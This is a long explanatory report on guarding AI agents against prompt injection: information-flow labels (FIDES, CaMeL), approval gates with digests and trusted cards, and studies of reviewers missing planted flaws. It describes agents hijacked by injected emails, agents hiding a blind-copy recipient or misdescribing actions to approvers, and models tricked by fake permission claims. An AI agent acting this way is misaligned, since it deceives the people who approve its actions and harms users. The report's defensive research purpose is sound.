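Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, with injected instructions meant to disrupt them. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. An ordinary agent without rules carried out 152 attacks. FIDES carried out 21 without rules and none with them. The researchers reached zero after setting aside three attacks that the benchmark had counted as successes.

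The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the rules cut the ordinary agent's score from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered 8 of the 42 points lost. Many of FIDES's failures in banking were intended, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Other failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES finished 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so some of the loss should disappear as models improve, but not the loss from tasks that depend on following instructions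 in untrusted text.

Published reports conflict on how well CaMeL completes tasks. Tallam and Miller give its completion rate as 67%, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls its performance "comparable" to that of unprotected agents. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a new run in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. SecureClaw is itself a rival system that completed 59 of those tasks, and its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison. A company considering CaMeL should therefore measure how much it reduces completion of the company's own tasks.

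A perfect score on AgentDojo also means less than it used to. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with a newer design on the Slack tasks, and both resisted all 105 attacks even with the rules switched off, so the benchmark could no longer show whether the rules worked. The better reason to trust the rules is that one can inspect the code and see which actions it permits.

### Product use up to 2026

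Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) lists the limitations of FIDES. If a developer forgets to label a source, FIDES treats its contents as trusted and public, which is the most dangerous default for a mailbox. Once untrusted text has entered the model's context, the rest of the run remains untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that text. When a rule blocks an action, FIDES can ask a person to allow it, but Microsoft says the request doesn't yet fully explain why the action was blocked.

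Microsoft and GitHub have also built experimental support into GitHub's command-line coding agent, though only for some of GitHub's own tools. GitHub's server can now label material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. Whether a repository is private is only a rough guide to whether its contents can be trusted. For example, if one of Jonas's colleagues copied a supplier's message into the company's private repository, the server would label it trusted.

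Some blocked actions are avoidable. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that the planning models in earlier systems had no access to the rules, so they needlessly tried actions that the rules blocked. Its planner, PRUDENTIA, has access to both the rules and the current label, so it can choose an allowed action instead. It can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of untrusted data, which makes that data trusted for the steps that follow. For example, Marta could endorse a delivery date once instead of approving every action that uses it.

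### Labels on the reply to Northfield

Suppose Marta asks her agent to tell Northfield whether the October delivery can come a week early, and to copy in the colleagues who received Northfield's email. Under the company's rules for replies to suppliers, every recipient must come from a trusted record, the body may quote the supplier, and links and attachments may not come from the supplier's text.

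Only the company's staff may read the order sheet, so any answer based on it is also restricted to staff, and Northfield couldn't get a reply. The company can solve this with an exception for yes-or-no answers. A quarantined model reads the sheet and returns yes or no, and the software inserts one of two sentences that the planning model has already written.

| Part of the reply | Source | Label | Result |
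|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield's address | The company's contacts | Trusted | Allowed |
| Colleagues' addresses | Northfield's email | Untrusted | Allowed once each one matches the staff directory |
| The answer | The order sheet | Trusted, staff only, yes or no | Allowed by the exception |
| A quoted sentence | Northfield's email | Untrusted | Allowed in the body |
| A link to a new price list | Northfield's email | Untrusted | Held |
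| An attached delivery form | Northfield's email | Untrusted | Held |

These rules would stop all three payloads from the first version of this example, even if Marta noticed none of them. The contract prices are for staff only and can't be expressed as a yes or no. The ninth address matches nobody in the directory. The link that lets outsiders edit the order sheet is also for staff only, if whoever set up the labels gave the link the same readers as the sheet.

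If the body has a single label, a web address inside the quoted sentence passes as quoted text, but many mail programs display it as a link. The gate has to find such addresses and apply the link rule to each one.

Marta also loses some convenience. She has to state the question herself, because the planning model doesn't read Northfield's email. If the true answer is "yes, but only before noon", a yes or no can't express it, so she has to write the sentence herself or approve a longer answer drawn from the sheet.

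### New bank details with a correct label

A few days later, an attacker who has broken into Northfield's mailbox emails Marta to say that Northfield has changed banks, and gives a new account number. Marta asks her agent to pass the news on to the accounts department. The email contains no injected instructions. The agent writes to the right colleagues and quotes the new number, with no links or attachments.

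Every label in this draft is correct. The number is labelled untrusted, and the rules allow untrusted text in the body. But the number is false, and if the accounts department uses it to pay for the €90,000 timber order, the attacker gets the money.

A label records where a statement came from, not whether it is true. The "untrusted" label is also lost when Marta sends the email, because her colleagues see only that it came from her. The gate can preserve part of the label by requiring the wording "according to Northfield's email of 12 October", so the accounts department at least knows whose claim it is.

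The score of zero for FIDES excludes attacks of this type. Costa and colleagues did not count injections that only changed a text, without redirecting the agent or revealing anything confidential. They mention an email that causes an empty summary, and say that a company could also require the text of a message to be trusted. In Marta's case, that stricter rule would block the false number, but also every other quotation from a supplier.

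Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, recommend checking an agent's output for override phrases, suspicious addresses and contradictions with the task. These checks would miss a planted account number in a polite sentence.

### Attacks by content

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that attackers don't need instructions, because they can supply false or one-sided information and let the agent draw its own conclusions. He compares two messages from a website that sells airline tickets. One instructs the agent to ignore cheaper competitors. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If the promise is true, the agent should probably buy there. A false promise would have the same wording, so a filter that looks for commands would flag neither.

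One study tested 19 models on 60 invented cases in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked them whether the document belonged in a summary for the user. On average, the models included it 88.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 included it least often, at 61.7%. The models included appeals from fake charities in almost every case.

Schlichtkrull's remedy is automated fact-checking. When he gave the models a refutation of the document and a warning about its source, 18 of the 19 passed on 10% or less. However, he had prepared the refutations himself, and he notes that the best fact-checking systems correctly verify only 60–65% of real claims. He also reports no results for honest documents, so it isn't clear how many of them the warned models would have left out. A fact-checking system would find little evidence about the bank details, since companies seldom publish their account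 numbers. The useful evidence would come from the paying company's own supplier records and from phoning the supplier.

### Whether agents will always fall for injections

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, go further and argue that separating instructions from data is the wrong aim. In their example, someone emails a request for a travel refund and writes that the head of department has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is real, and an agent that ignores all outside claims will also refuse refunds that somebody did approve.

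Applied to Northfield, their formal argument covers two situations: either the supplier really has changed banks, or an attacker has sent the same email from the same mailbox. A gate with no other information must treat both alike. If it lets the new number through with probability *p*, it makes a mistake with probability *p* in the attack and 1 − *p* in the honest case. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. For example, a gate that passes only one such email in ten stops 90% of the attacks, but also 90% of the genuine changes.

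The proof is sound but narrower than the title suggests. It applies only where the two situations look identical to whoever decides, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that further verification can remove the ambiguity. They expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision, but the proof doesn't show this.

Their experiments show how easily a false claim of permission can mislead a model. An assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to summarise emails, and the user hadn't authorised it to send any. Ordinary deceptive emails made it send something in 0.67% of cases. When another model kept rewriting the emails, the attack eventually succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by making it look as though the user had already agreed.

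That assistant had no labels and no fixed plan, so the result doesn't count against CaMeL. If a planning model sees only a request for a summary, nothing in that request calls for a sending step, and no email can add one later. Another of their experiments supports fixed rules. In it, a colleague emailed two requests, one that the user had authorised and one, to write to an outsider, that she hadn't. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases, but in none when the user had said that outside emails needed her approval. The same instruction reduced the rate for the older GPT-5.2 from 65% to 12%. Software that enforced the rule would not have depended on the model to follow it.

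Supporters of design-level guarantees accept that the guarantees are incomplete. CaMeL's developers, quoted by Willison, write that prompt injection is "not fully solved" and that users have to write and maintain the rules. Willison supports such designs because a filter that catches 99% of attacks still fails when attackers look for the remaining 1%. Beurer-Kellner and ten co-authors accept that a secure agent can't solve arbitrary tasks (abstract reproduced in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). Microsoft wants to consult the user only when it matters, with a dialogue that shows where the untrusted data came from.

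This answers much of the objection, because the person Microsoft consults can obtain information that the gate doesn't have. If the gate holds the new account number and shows that its only source is an email, Marta can tell the two situations apart by calling Northfield on the number in the company's contacts. She can't do this for every statement a supplier makes, so the company has to decide which ones justify a call. Holding every new account number is worthwhile because suppliers rarely change banks and a mistake could cost €90,000. Delivery dates change all the time, and a false one usually wastes a morning at the loading dock.

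## Cleaning the draft and showing the approver what will be executed

Information-flow labels control which text may enter a draft, and the earlier checks look for particular carriers. The gate still has to run those checks in a workable order, show Marta the result, and make sure the email she approves is the one that leaves the company.

### Seven steps in a fixed order

A gate could process Marta's reply to Northfield like this:

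| Step | What the gate does | Why at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decode | Turns the codes used for transport back into characters | No check works on text it can't read |
| 2. Normalise | Settles on one spelling where Unicode allows several, and applies the rules for invisible characters | Equal texts have to compare as equal |
| 3. Parse | Divides the draft into fields, paragraphs, links and attachments | A rule about links has to know what is a link |
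| 4. Rebuild | Writes a new draft from permitted kinds of element only | Anything the gate didn't recognise stays behind |
| 5. Display | Generates the approval view from the new draft | Marta has to see the draft after its last change |
| 6. Fix a digest | Stores a hash of the new draft, including all its fields, with her approval | Her decision then covers this draft and no other |
| 7. Compare | Computes the hash again just before sending, and stops if it differs | Someone may have changed the draft while it waited |

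The checks on recipients, links and attachments run between steps 4 and 5, because only the rebuilt draft will go out.

An email can contain several layers of encoding. The body may be encoded in base64, HTML represents an ampersand as `&amp;`, and a web address represents a space as `%20`. The gate should decode each layer exactly as many times as the receiving program will. If it decodes an address once more than the browser does, it checks a different address from the one the browser opens.

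Published designs use a similar order. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that converts the proposed action to canonical form, checks it, and then executes it only with a one-time permission for that same action.

### What goes wrong when the gate checks too early

Suppose the company holds every outgoing email that contains the word "margin", which appears in its price calculations. The gate searches for the word first and removes zero-width characters afterwards. If one of those characters splits the word, the search misses it. The gate then removes the character, and the email goes out with the word intact.

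Normalising a file after checking it can also create a formula. OWASP's list of characters that should not begin a spreadsheet cell includes the full-width equals sign, which some programs treat as ordinary text. If a gate checks only for the normal equals sign and then normalises the file, the full-width sign becomes a normal one, and every program treats the cell as a formula.

Deleting a forbidden piece of text can join the text on either side into a new forbidden piece. Engineers can test for this by running the cleaning twice. If the second run changes anything, the first left something behind, and the gate should reject the draft.

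The gate should keep a copy of the decoded text before normalising it, and run two checks on that copy. It has to count invisible characters before it removes them, and compare look-alike names before it converts them to lowercase.

### What normalising damages

Unicode defines a mild form of normalisation, NFC, and a stronger one, NFKC. NFC merges different encodings of the same character, such as an é stored as one character and an é stored as an e plus an accent, and rarely harms ordinary text. NFKC also replaces typographic variants, so "20 m² of boards" in an order becomes "20 m2 of boards".

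NFKC does more damage to fractions. It replaces ½ with a 1, a fraction slash and a 2, so a board thickness of "1½ inches" becomes "11⁄2 inches", which a reader may take for five and a half. A furniture maker's gate therefore can't apply NFKC to its orders.

The gate can use NFC for the draft and NFKC only for a temporary copy that it searches for words. If the receiving program applies NFKC on its own, the recipient's version then differs from Marta's. For email addresses and file names, the gate can prevent this by holding any value that NFKC would change. In running text, it is better to accept the difference than to corrupt the measurements.

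### Rebuilding from permitted elements

A filter that deletes dangerous elements misses any that its developers didn't think of. Copilot's link filter, for example, missed links written in an alternative notation. The gate can instead rebuild the draft, copying only the words of each paragraph, list and heading and the links that have passed its checks.

This also deals with the contract prices hidden below Marta's signature. The new draft drops the agent's font colours and sizes, so white or tiny text appears in black at normal size. Marta sees the prices in the approval view, and the gate doesn't need to check whether anyone meant to hide them.

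Rebuilding a file removes some formatting, such as coloured cells and unusual tables. It also breaks digital signatures. If Marta forwards a signed contract and the gate changes even one byte, the recipient's program will show a warning that the document was altered. The gate has to pass such a file on unchanged and notify Marta that it hasn't been cleaned.

### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature covers the bytes of a document, but the person signing reads a program's rendering of them. Security engineers have long called for the two to match, a requirement known as "what you see is what you sign". Hardware wallets, small devices used to approve cryptocurrency payments, do this by showing the payment details on their own screen, where malicious software on the computer can't alter them.

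Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, applies the principle to agents and points out two differences from payments. The agent usually writes the approval prompt itself, even though an attacker may have hijacked it. Its action may also be a command that only a specialist can interpret, whereas a payment is easy to describe. Weng therefore wants a separate program to observe the real action, describe it, and mark anything it can't explain as "uninspectable".

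Online payments in Europe follow a rule of this type. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), payment providers must link the customer's authentication to a specific amount and payee, which *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU regulation, calls "dynamic linking". The provider has to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, generate a code specific to both, and accept it only for the payment the payer agreed to. If Marta approves €90,000 for Northfield and malware then replaces the account number, her code no longer works. The rule doesn't help if the number was already false when she approved it, as in the email about new bank details.

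The regulation also covers batch payments, where the code must be specific to the total and to the payees. Someone asked the EBA how this could work for a file with thousands of account numbers. A computer can quickly hash them all, but no approver will read them, so the approval covers far more than the approver has seen.

### Canonical form and the digest

The hash in step 6 must depend only on what the draft does. Suppose one program stores an email's subject before its recipients and another stores it after them. The effect is the same, but the bytes and the hash differ, so the gate would stop a harmless email. Sorting the fields by a fixed rule prevents this.

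A canonical form can be too fine, so that the same action produces different hashes and a valid approval is refused. This is annoying but safe. Kodathala and colleagues found an instance in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which writes decimal numbers in Python's style. Three of five sample numbers would have produced a different hash in another programming language. A form that is too coarse is dangerous because one approval then fits two different actions. Kodathala and colleagues' own gateway reduces a web address to its protocol, domain, port and path. A gate for drafts has to keep the query too, since it can carry leaked data.

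Even a perfect hash of the draft can't detect changes outside the draft. Marta may approve an email to the mailing list "timber-team", and somebody may add an outsider to the list before the email goes out. The unchanged email would then also go to the outsider. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent" and measured it on 1,377 actions proposed by real agents in four test settings. When the approval covered only the tool call or its arguments, 7.8% of the actions had a broader and unsafe effect by the time they ran. A wrapper that worked out the effect in advance, and checked it again just before execution, let no such actions through.

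The gate should therefore expand the list for the approval view and again at step 7. It can send the email if somebody has left the list, but must get approval again if somebody has joined. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe using preconditions for this. In their example, a teacher approves the release of a make-up quiz, and the approval records the student, the times, a hash of the questions, and the conditions that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it isn't yet public. If either condition no longer holds, the approval doesn't apply.

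The gate should compare the hash at the last point it controls. Many companies' mail servers add a legal footer or rewrite links for scanning after the email leaves the gate, so a comparison with the delivered email would fail every time. The gate should also send its own stored copy, so that the agent cannot supply a new one.

### A blind copy on two kinds of approval view

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much trusted rendering contributes. In their main example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the boss. The agent also sends a blind copy to an outsider and leaves this out of its otherwise truthful description of the email. Fifteen current language models from nine vendors acted as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description, and one wrote that the action matched the request "exactly". They all refused when they instead saw a card that the gateway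 had generated from the actual call, which named both recipients in its title.

The full test had 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious, such as an unusually large payment the user had asked for. Each model judged each case four times per view.

| Result | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused, all models together | 30% | 98% |
| Worst and best model | 13% and 52% | 90% and 100% |
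| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

Most of the 16% refusal rate comes from the test material. The researchers used placeholders such as "<report placeholder>" as message text to avoid real content. The card displayed them, and several models objected that the user had asked for a report, not a placeholder. The 11 requests, 15 models and four rounds produced 660 decisions, of which 103 were refusals. The models gave the placeholder as the reason for 88 of those. The other 15 refusals are about 2% of all decisions.

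The gap between 30% and 98% is due more to what the views showed than to the models' judgement. When the agent had hidden a recipient, lied about the action or pushed text out of sight, its description contained nothing suspicious, so no approver could have caught the attack from that description. The models refused none of these attacks when shown the description and all of them when shown the card. With the card, their lowest score was 88%, on attacks that put a plausible wrong value in plain view.

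The study had no human participants. Besides the models, it used simulated approvers with error rates the researchers assumed, so it gives no catch rate for Marta. A company that lets a model approve drafts faces a further risk, because the model reads the draft's text on the card, and that text may be written to influence it. Few of the 23 attacks contained text aimed at the reviewing model.

### Six rules for the card

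The card in these tests followed six rules:

1. It puts values in quotation marks and shows their type, so that a yes-or-no setting never looks the same as the word "true".
2. It writes out invisible characters as codes, replaces long runs of blanks with a count, and shortens long values with a warning and a button to expand them.
3. It shows field names that the agent chose in a separate section, so none of them can pass for one of the card's own labels.
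4. It names every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title, and checks each for first-time use.
5. It flags any command that has program code written into it.
6. It folds away the agent's own explanation and marks it as untrusted.

The last rule may not go far enough. One simulated approver believed the agent's words whenever they were on the screen. With forged descriptions, 54% of attacks got past that approver, both on the trusted card and on a card whose text the agent had written. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. It made almost no difference to the 15 models, which ignored the explanation once they had the card. A company loses little by leaving out the agent's explanation, since it is no evidence that a draft is clean.

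### Where approvals fail

The researchers built 12 attacks on the approval step and ran them against several real designs. The table groups the failures they found or tested:

| Where it fails | Types of failure | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver sees | Concealed recipients, padded or reordered text, imitation labels, two actions with the same card | Trusted rendering under the six rules |
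| What the approval covers | Amounts that cancel out, ambiguous encodings, a page that shows one action and gets another approved, an agent that registers itself as approver | A strict canonical form, an honest approval page, and registration that only a person can complete |
| What runs afterwards | Changed details, a reused approval, a standing permission stretched to a new recipient, a large action split into small ones | A digest, single use, an expiry time, and limits on totals |
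| How often the agent asks | A flood of requests | A cap on open requests, which helps only partly |

When an approval wasn't tied to a specific action, attacks that changed the action's details, replayed the approval or extended a permission beyond its scope succeeded every time. The researchers' own gateway, which ties each approval to its action and executes only its stored copy of that action, stopped all of these attacks. Flooding the approver with requests still worked in 45% to 60% of runs against one simulated approver, even with limits on requests, because each remaining request gave that approver another chance to make a mistake.

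The researchers' gateway sends the card to the user's phone, where a passkey signs the digest. Using a second device had no measurable benefit in the experiments. A trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because only the phone version offered a standing permission. But the attacker was never allowed to tamper with the computer's display, so the experiments were unlikely to show a benefit from using the phone. The phone still makes sense if the computer may be compromised, or if the company later has to prove who approved what.

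### What ten agent toolkits do with an approval

Most companies will build their gate on a toolkit that already has an approval function. Kodathala and colleagues ran nine of these toolkits and only read the code of a tenth, OpenClaw.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the action that runs have to be the approved one? | Yes in three of the eight they could measure, partly in one, no in four |
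| Can one approval run an action twice? | Yes in five of seven, after someone restores an earlier state of the program |
| Is there a limit on open requests? | In none of the seven they could measure |
| Does it produce a signed record that an outsider can check? | In none, judging from the documentation and code |
| Does it include a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits length? | Only OpenClaw |

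The three that passed the first test are OpenAI's Agents SDK, the code approval in Microsoft's AutoGen, and the Python toolkit for MCP. In LangGraph, Agno and Pydantic AI, whoever can resume the paused program, or supply its history, can change what runs after the approval. In CrewAI, a later part of the program can do so, which the researchers consider less serious. They didn't test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, which many programmers use.

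These results describe what a developer gets by default. A team can close several of the gaps itself by storing the approved call and resuming the program only from a service it trusts. It has to write the approval card anyway, because all the toolkits that pass on structured data leave the display to the developer. MCP's approval form forwards whatever text the tool supplies. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, so an approver could not have told them apart.

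### A card for agents that use a browser

Trusted rendering is harder when an agent fills in web pages, because the site may belong to the attacker. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a button labelled "Save draft" that transfers 5,000 to a stranger. A normal approval prompt repeats the button's label. The paper's card instead takes the recipient, amount and destination from the form itself, and appears in the browser's own window, where the page can't alter it. Just before the browser submits the form, the software compares the outgoing data with the approved values.

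They tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks, with five main models:

| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt with the page's own label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The card therefore barely reduced the number of completed tasks. The 78% in the top row is an average, and the paper is inconsistent about the range for individual models. The abstract and the results give 68% to 100%, while the list of contributions gives 80% to 100%. The results table supports the wider range, since its lowest figure is 68%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without that model, the range would start at 80%. Three of the five models had 20 trials or fewer.

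The researchers simulated an approver who refuses every action that the card marks as high-risk and accepts the rest, so a program that blocked all marked actions without asking anyone would also have scored zero. The result shows that the software marked or blocked every attack in this collection, but it does not show whether a person would heed the mark.

The software raised no false alarms for a similar reason. It marks an outside recipient as risky if the user's request doesn't mention the address, and in the legitimate scenarios the user had either supplied the recipient or didn't need one. Marta asks her agent to answer Northfield without typing an address, so the card would mark her normal reply as risky. A gate for her would also have to accept addresses from the company's contacts.

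The final comparison also shows how a canonical form can be too coarse. According to the paper, it ignores spaces and capitals in recipients and compares the digits of amounts. If it ignores everything in an amount except the digits, including decimal points and commas, it treats €20.00 and €2,000 as the same amount.

### How much to show

An approval prompt can be accurate and still not help the approver. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The line `python3 setup.py` is accurate, but whoever approves it also approves everything in that script without reading it.

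Translating commands into effects has limits. In Weng's tests, a prototype marked 87.0% of 28,798 everyday commands as uninspectable. In a separate collection of 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary programs, it let 10.0% pass without a warning. An approver who sees "uninspectable" on nearly nine out of ten prompts will soon stop treating it as a warning. Weng attributes both figures to the list of trusted programs, since a longer list reduces prompts but lets more misuse pass without a warning. Emails and invitations are easier to translate because they have a limited number of fields with known meanings.

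In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how the amount of detail shown affects people's judgments of approval requests. They split 80 volunteers among four approval views and had each judge 12 requests. In a typical case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asked to send the auditor a file, and only its earlier steps revealed that the file contained the raw invoices.

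| View | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but it took the volunteers more than twice as long and they found the work much more demanding. The organised view used only facts from the log, but put the original instruction at the top and stated the consequence in one sentence, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. People decided faster with it. They also seemed to approve fewer harmful requests, but this difference is uncertain. After adjustment it is 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The organised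 view didn't help when a violation depended on several linked steps. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, so the percentages don't apply to an office where almost every draft is fine.

If Marta's company has 1,000 drafts a day and each review takes the median time, staff will spend about 4.5 hours a day reviewing them with the short description, 9.2 hours with the organised view and 10.7 hours with the full log. A company can reasonably use the organised view for drafts that go to outsiders or include a file, and the short description for notes to colleagues.

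Showing the approver too little is also risky. When Kodathala and colleagues showed a simulated approver only the payee and the amount, as in online banking, 20% of attacks succeeded, against 6% with the full card. The attacks the approver missed were in parts that the short view omitted, such as an email's text or an additional recipient. The payee and amount may be enough to describe a bank transfer, but an email can do harm through any of its fields.

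The gate can shorten the view safely if it folds away only what its own code has matched with a trusted record. Marta's reply with the ninth address in the copy line might then look like this:

```
SEND EMAIL to 10 recipients, 1 of them new

New         "anna.smit@makers.example"
            one letter away from "anna.smit@maker.example" (colleague)
Known       Northfield and 8 colleagues                      [show]
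Replies to  Marta
Links       none
Attached    none

Text        "Dear Piet, the October delivery can come a week
            early. Kind regards, Marta"

Quoted      Northfield's email, same as the original         [show]
```

Under the fourth display rule, the title would list all ten addresses, and the stranger's would again be one of many. Here it appears alone, because the gate has found the other nine in the company's contacts and staff directory. The drawback is that Marta may not notice a real colleague who shouldn't receive the email. The gate can reduce that risk by also listing anyone who wasn't on Northfield's original message.

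Folding the quoted email saves the most space, since a long thread can fill several screens. The gate cleans Northfield's original email the same way and folds the quotation only if the two match. It should still show any passage that was invisible in the original and that the rebuilding has turned into ordinary text, because Marta has never seen that passage and it may be the instruction that hijacked her agent.

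## How often reviewers notice planted flaws

The card for Marta's reply shows the stranger's address on its own line, but she still has to notice it and refuse to send. No published study seems to have measured how often people notice an injected payload in a draft that an agent prepared. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted flaws in code or spreadsheets, and from two recent experiments in which people approved or refused an agent's actions. In the planted-flaw experiments, people working alone found between 3% and about two thirds of the flaws. The share they found depended mainly on how familiar the flaw was and whether anyone had asked them to look for it.

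### Reviewers of code

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review a Java change of about 140 lines. Most had at least three years of professional experience, and they knew only that the study was about code review. Each person got one of two versions. One was open to SQL injection, which programmers learn about from textbooks. The other accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, so a user could gain an unfair advantage.

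Of the 80 reviewers given the textbook flaw, 52 found it (65%). Of the 66 given the negative number flaw, 14 found it (21%, although the paper's text gives 18%). Both flaws occur because the program doesn't check its input, so reviewers probably found the textbook flaw more often because it was more familiar. The altered comparison in Jonas's access check is more like the negative number flaw, since it doesn't match a well-known pattern.

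The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the textbook flaw found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number did. In all, 60 of the 146 reviewers never found their flaw. The change also contained an ordinary bug, and in eight explanations for missing the negative number, reviewers said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. An approver who finds one mistake in a draft should therefore keep checking for others.

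In a second experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 people a 160-line change with two flaws. It wrote users' passwords into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method. The researchers varied the instructions:

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged passwords | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
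| Look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist of 22 items | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a checklist of 7 items chosen for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but its own count is 28 of 41, which is 68%.

The only person in the top row who noticed the logged passwords worked at a bank that warns its staff about this type of mistake. Others in that group said they had focused on the code's structure, and one had assumed that somebody else would check its security. Jonas could easily make the same assumption if his company also runs a scanner.

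When reviewers were asked for a security review, the share of flaws found rose from 12% to 54%, pooling the two flaws. That is about four and a half times as many, a very large effect for one sentence of instructions. The abstract's figure of "eight times as probable" is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. These reviewers may also have been more patient than most, since 357 of the 522 people who opened the link didn't finish.

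In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better at finding them.

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) comes closer to Jonas's situation, because the flaws came from an AI tool. In a laboratory study, 30 professional developers worked on three programming tasks, some of them with an assistant that the researchers had manipulated to suggest insecure code. Developers with a manipulated chat assistant used insecure code more often than those with a manipulated autocomplete tool or no tool. A chat assistant supplies whole blocks of finished code, as an agent does, and developers may examine these less closely than a line they are typing themselves.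 However, the study measured what developers accepted while writing code, not what they would notice in a separate review.

### Spreadsheets and documents

Raymond Panko ran a similar experiment with spreadsheets, published in 1999 as *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*. Sixty students inspected a spreadsheet in which he had planted eight errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors and overestimated how well they had done. They knew they were looking for errors, and he took care to keep them from rushing. Marta, who has 200 rows to check and other work waiting, is probably less likely to notice the wrong price in row 118.

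In proofreading research, readers are better at catching typing errors that produce nonsense words than ones that produce other real words. Most payloads in a letter or an invitation resemble the real-word errors. A false account number looks like any other account number, and an added recipient has a normal address.

### Why people miss rare flaws more often

All the material in the code and spreadsheet experiments contained a flaw, whereas perhaps one draft in 30,000 does at Marta's company. People are worse at searching for things they rarely find.

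The best-known demonstration is *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in 2005. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff screen luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Searchers who rarely find anything tend to give up on each picture sooner. They also want stronger evidence before they report a find, because most of their earlier suspicions were wrong. This sensibly avoids false alarms, but it makes attacks easier to miss. Marta would be right 99.997% of the time if she approved every draft unread.

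Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of the misses were accidental key presses. People who press the "nothing there" key hundreds of times in a row sometimes press it before they can stop themselves. When volunteers could take back their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues replied the same year with a study that used harder pictures of luggage, in which letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect. They also found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved later searches, which is an argument for seeded tests.

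The effect also occurs in real work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. An "undo" button at a commit gate, such as a short delay before an email leaves, is worth having, but it corrects only the slips.

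These percentages can't be applied directly to drafts. The rarest condition in the 2005 experiment, one in a hundred, is still 300 times as common as one in 30,000. A tool in a picture is also visible to anyone who looks at the right spot, but a reviewer can recognize a wrong delivery address only by comparing it with something else. The effect very likely runs in the same direction, though, because Marta learns from each harmless draft that careful reading changes nothing. After a year without an attack, she will probably be less likely to catch one than she was in her first week.

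### What people do with an agent's requests

Even a rested reviewer can miss a flaw when flaws are rare. *Approval fatigue* is a separate problem, in which people pay less attention to each request because they receive so many. The two occur together in practice because requiring approval for everything produces many requests, nearly all of them harmless.

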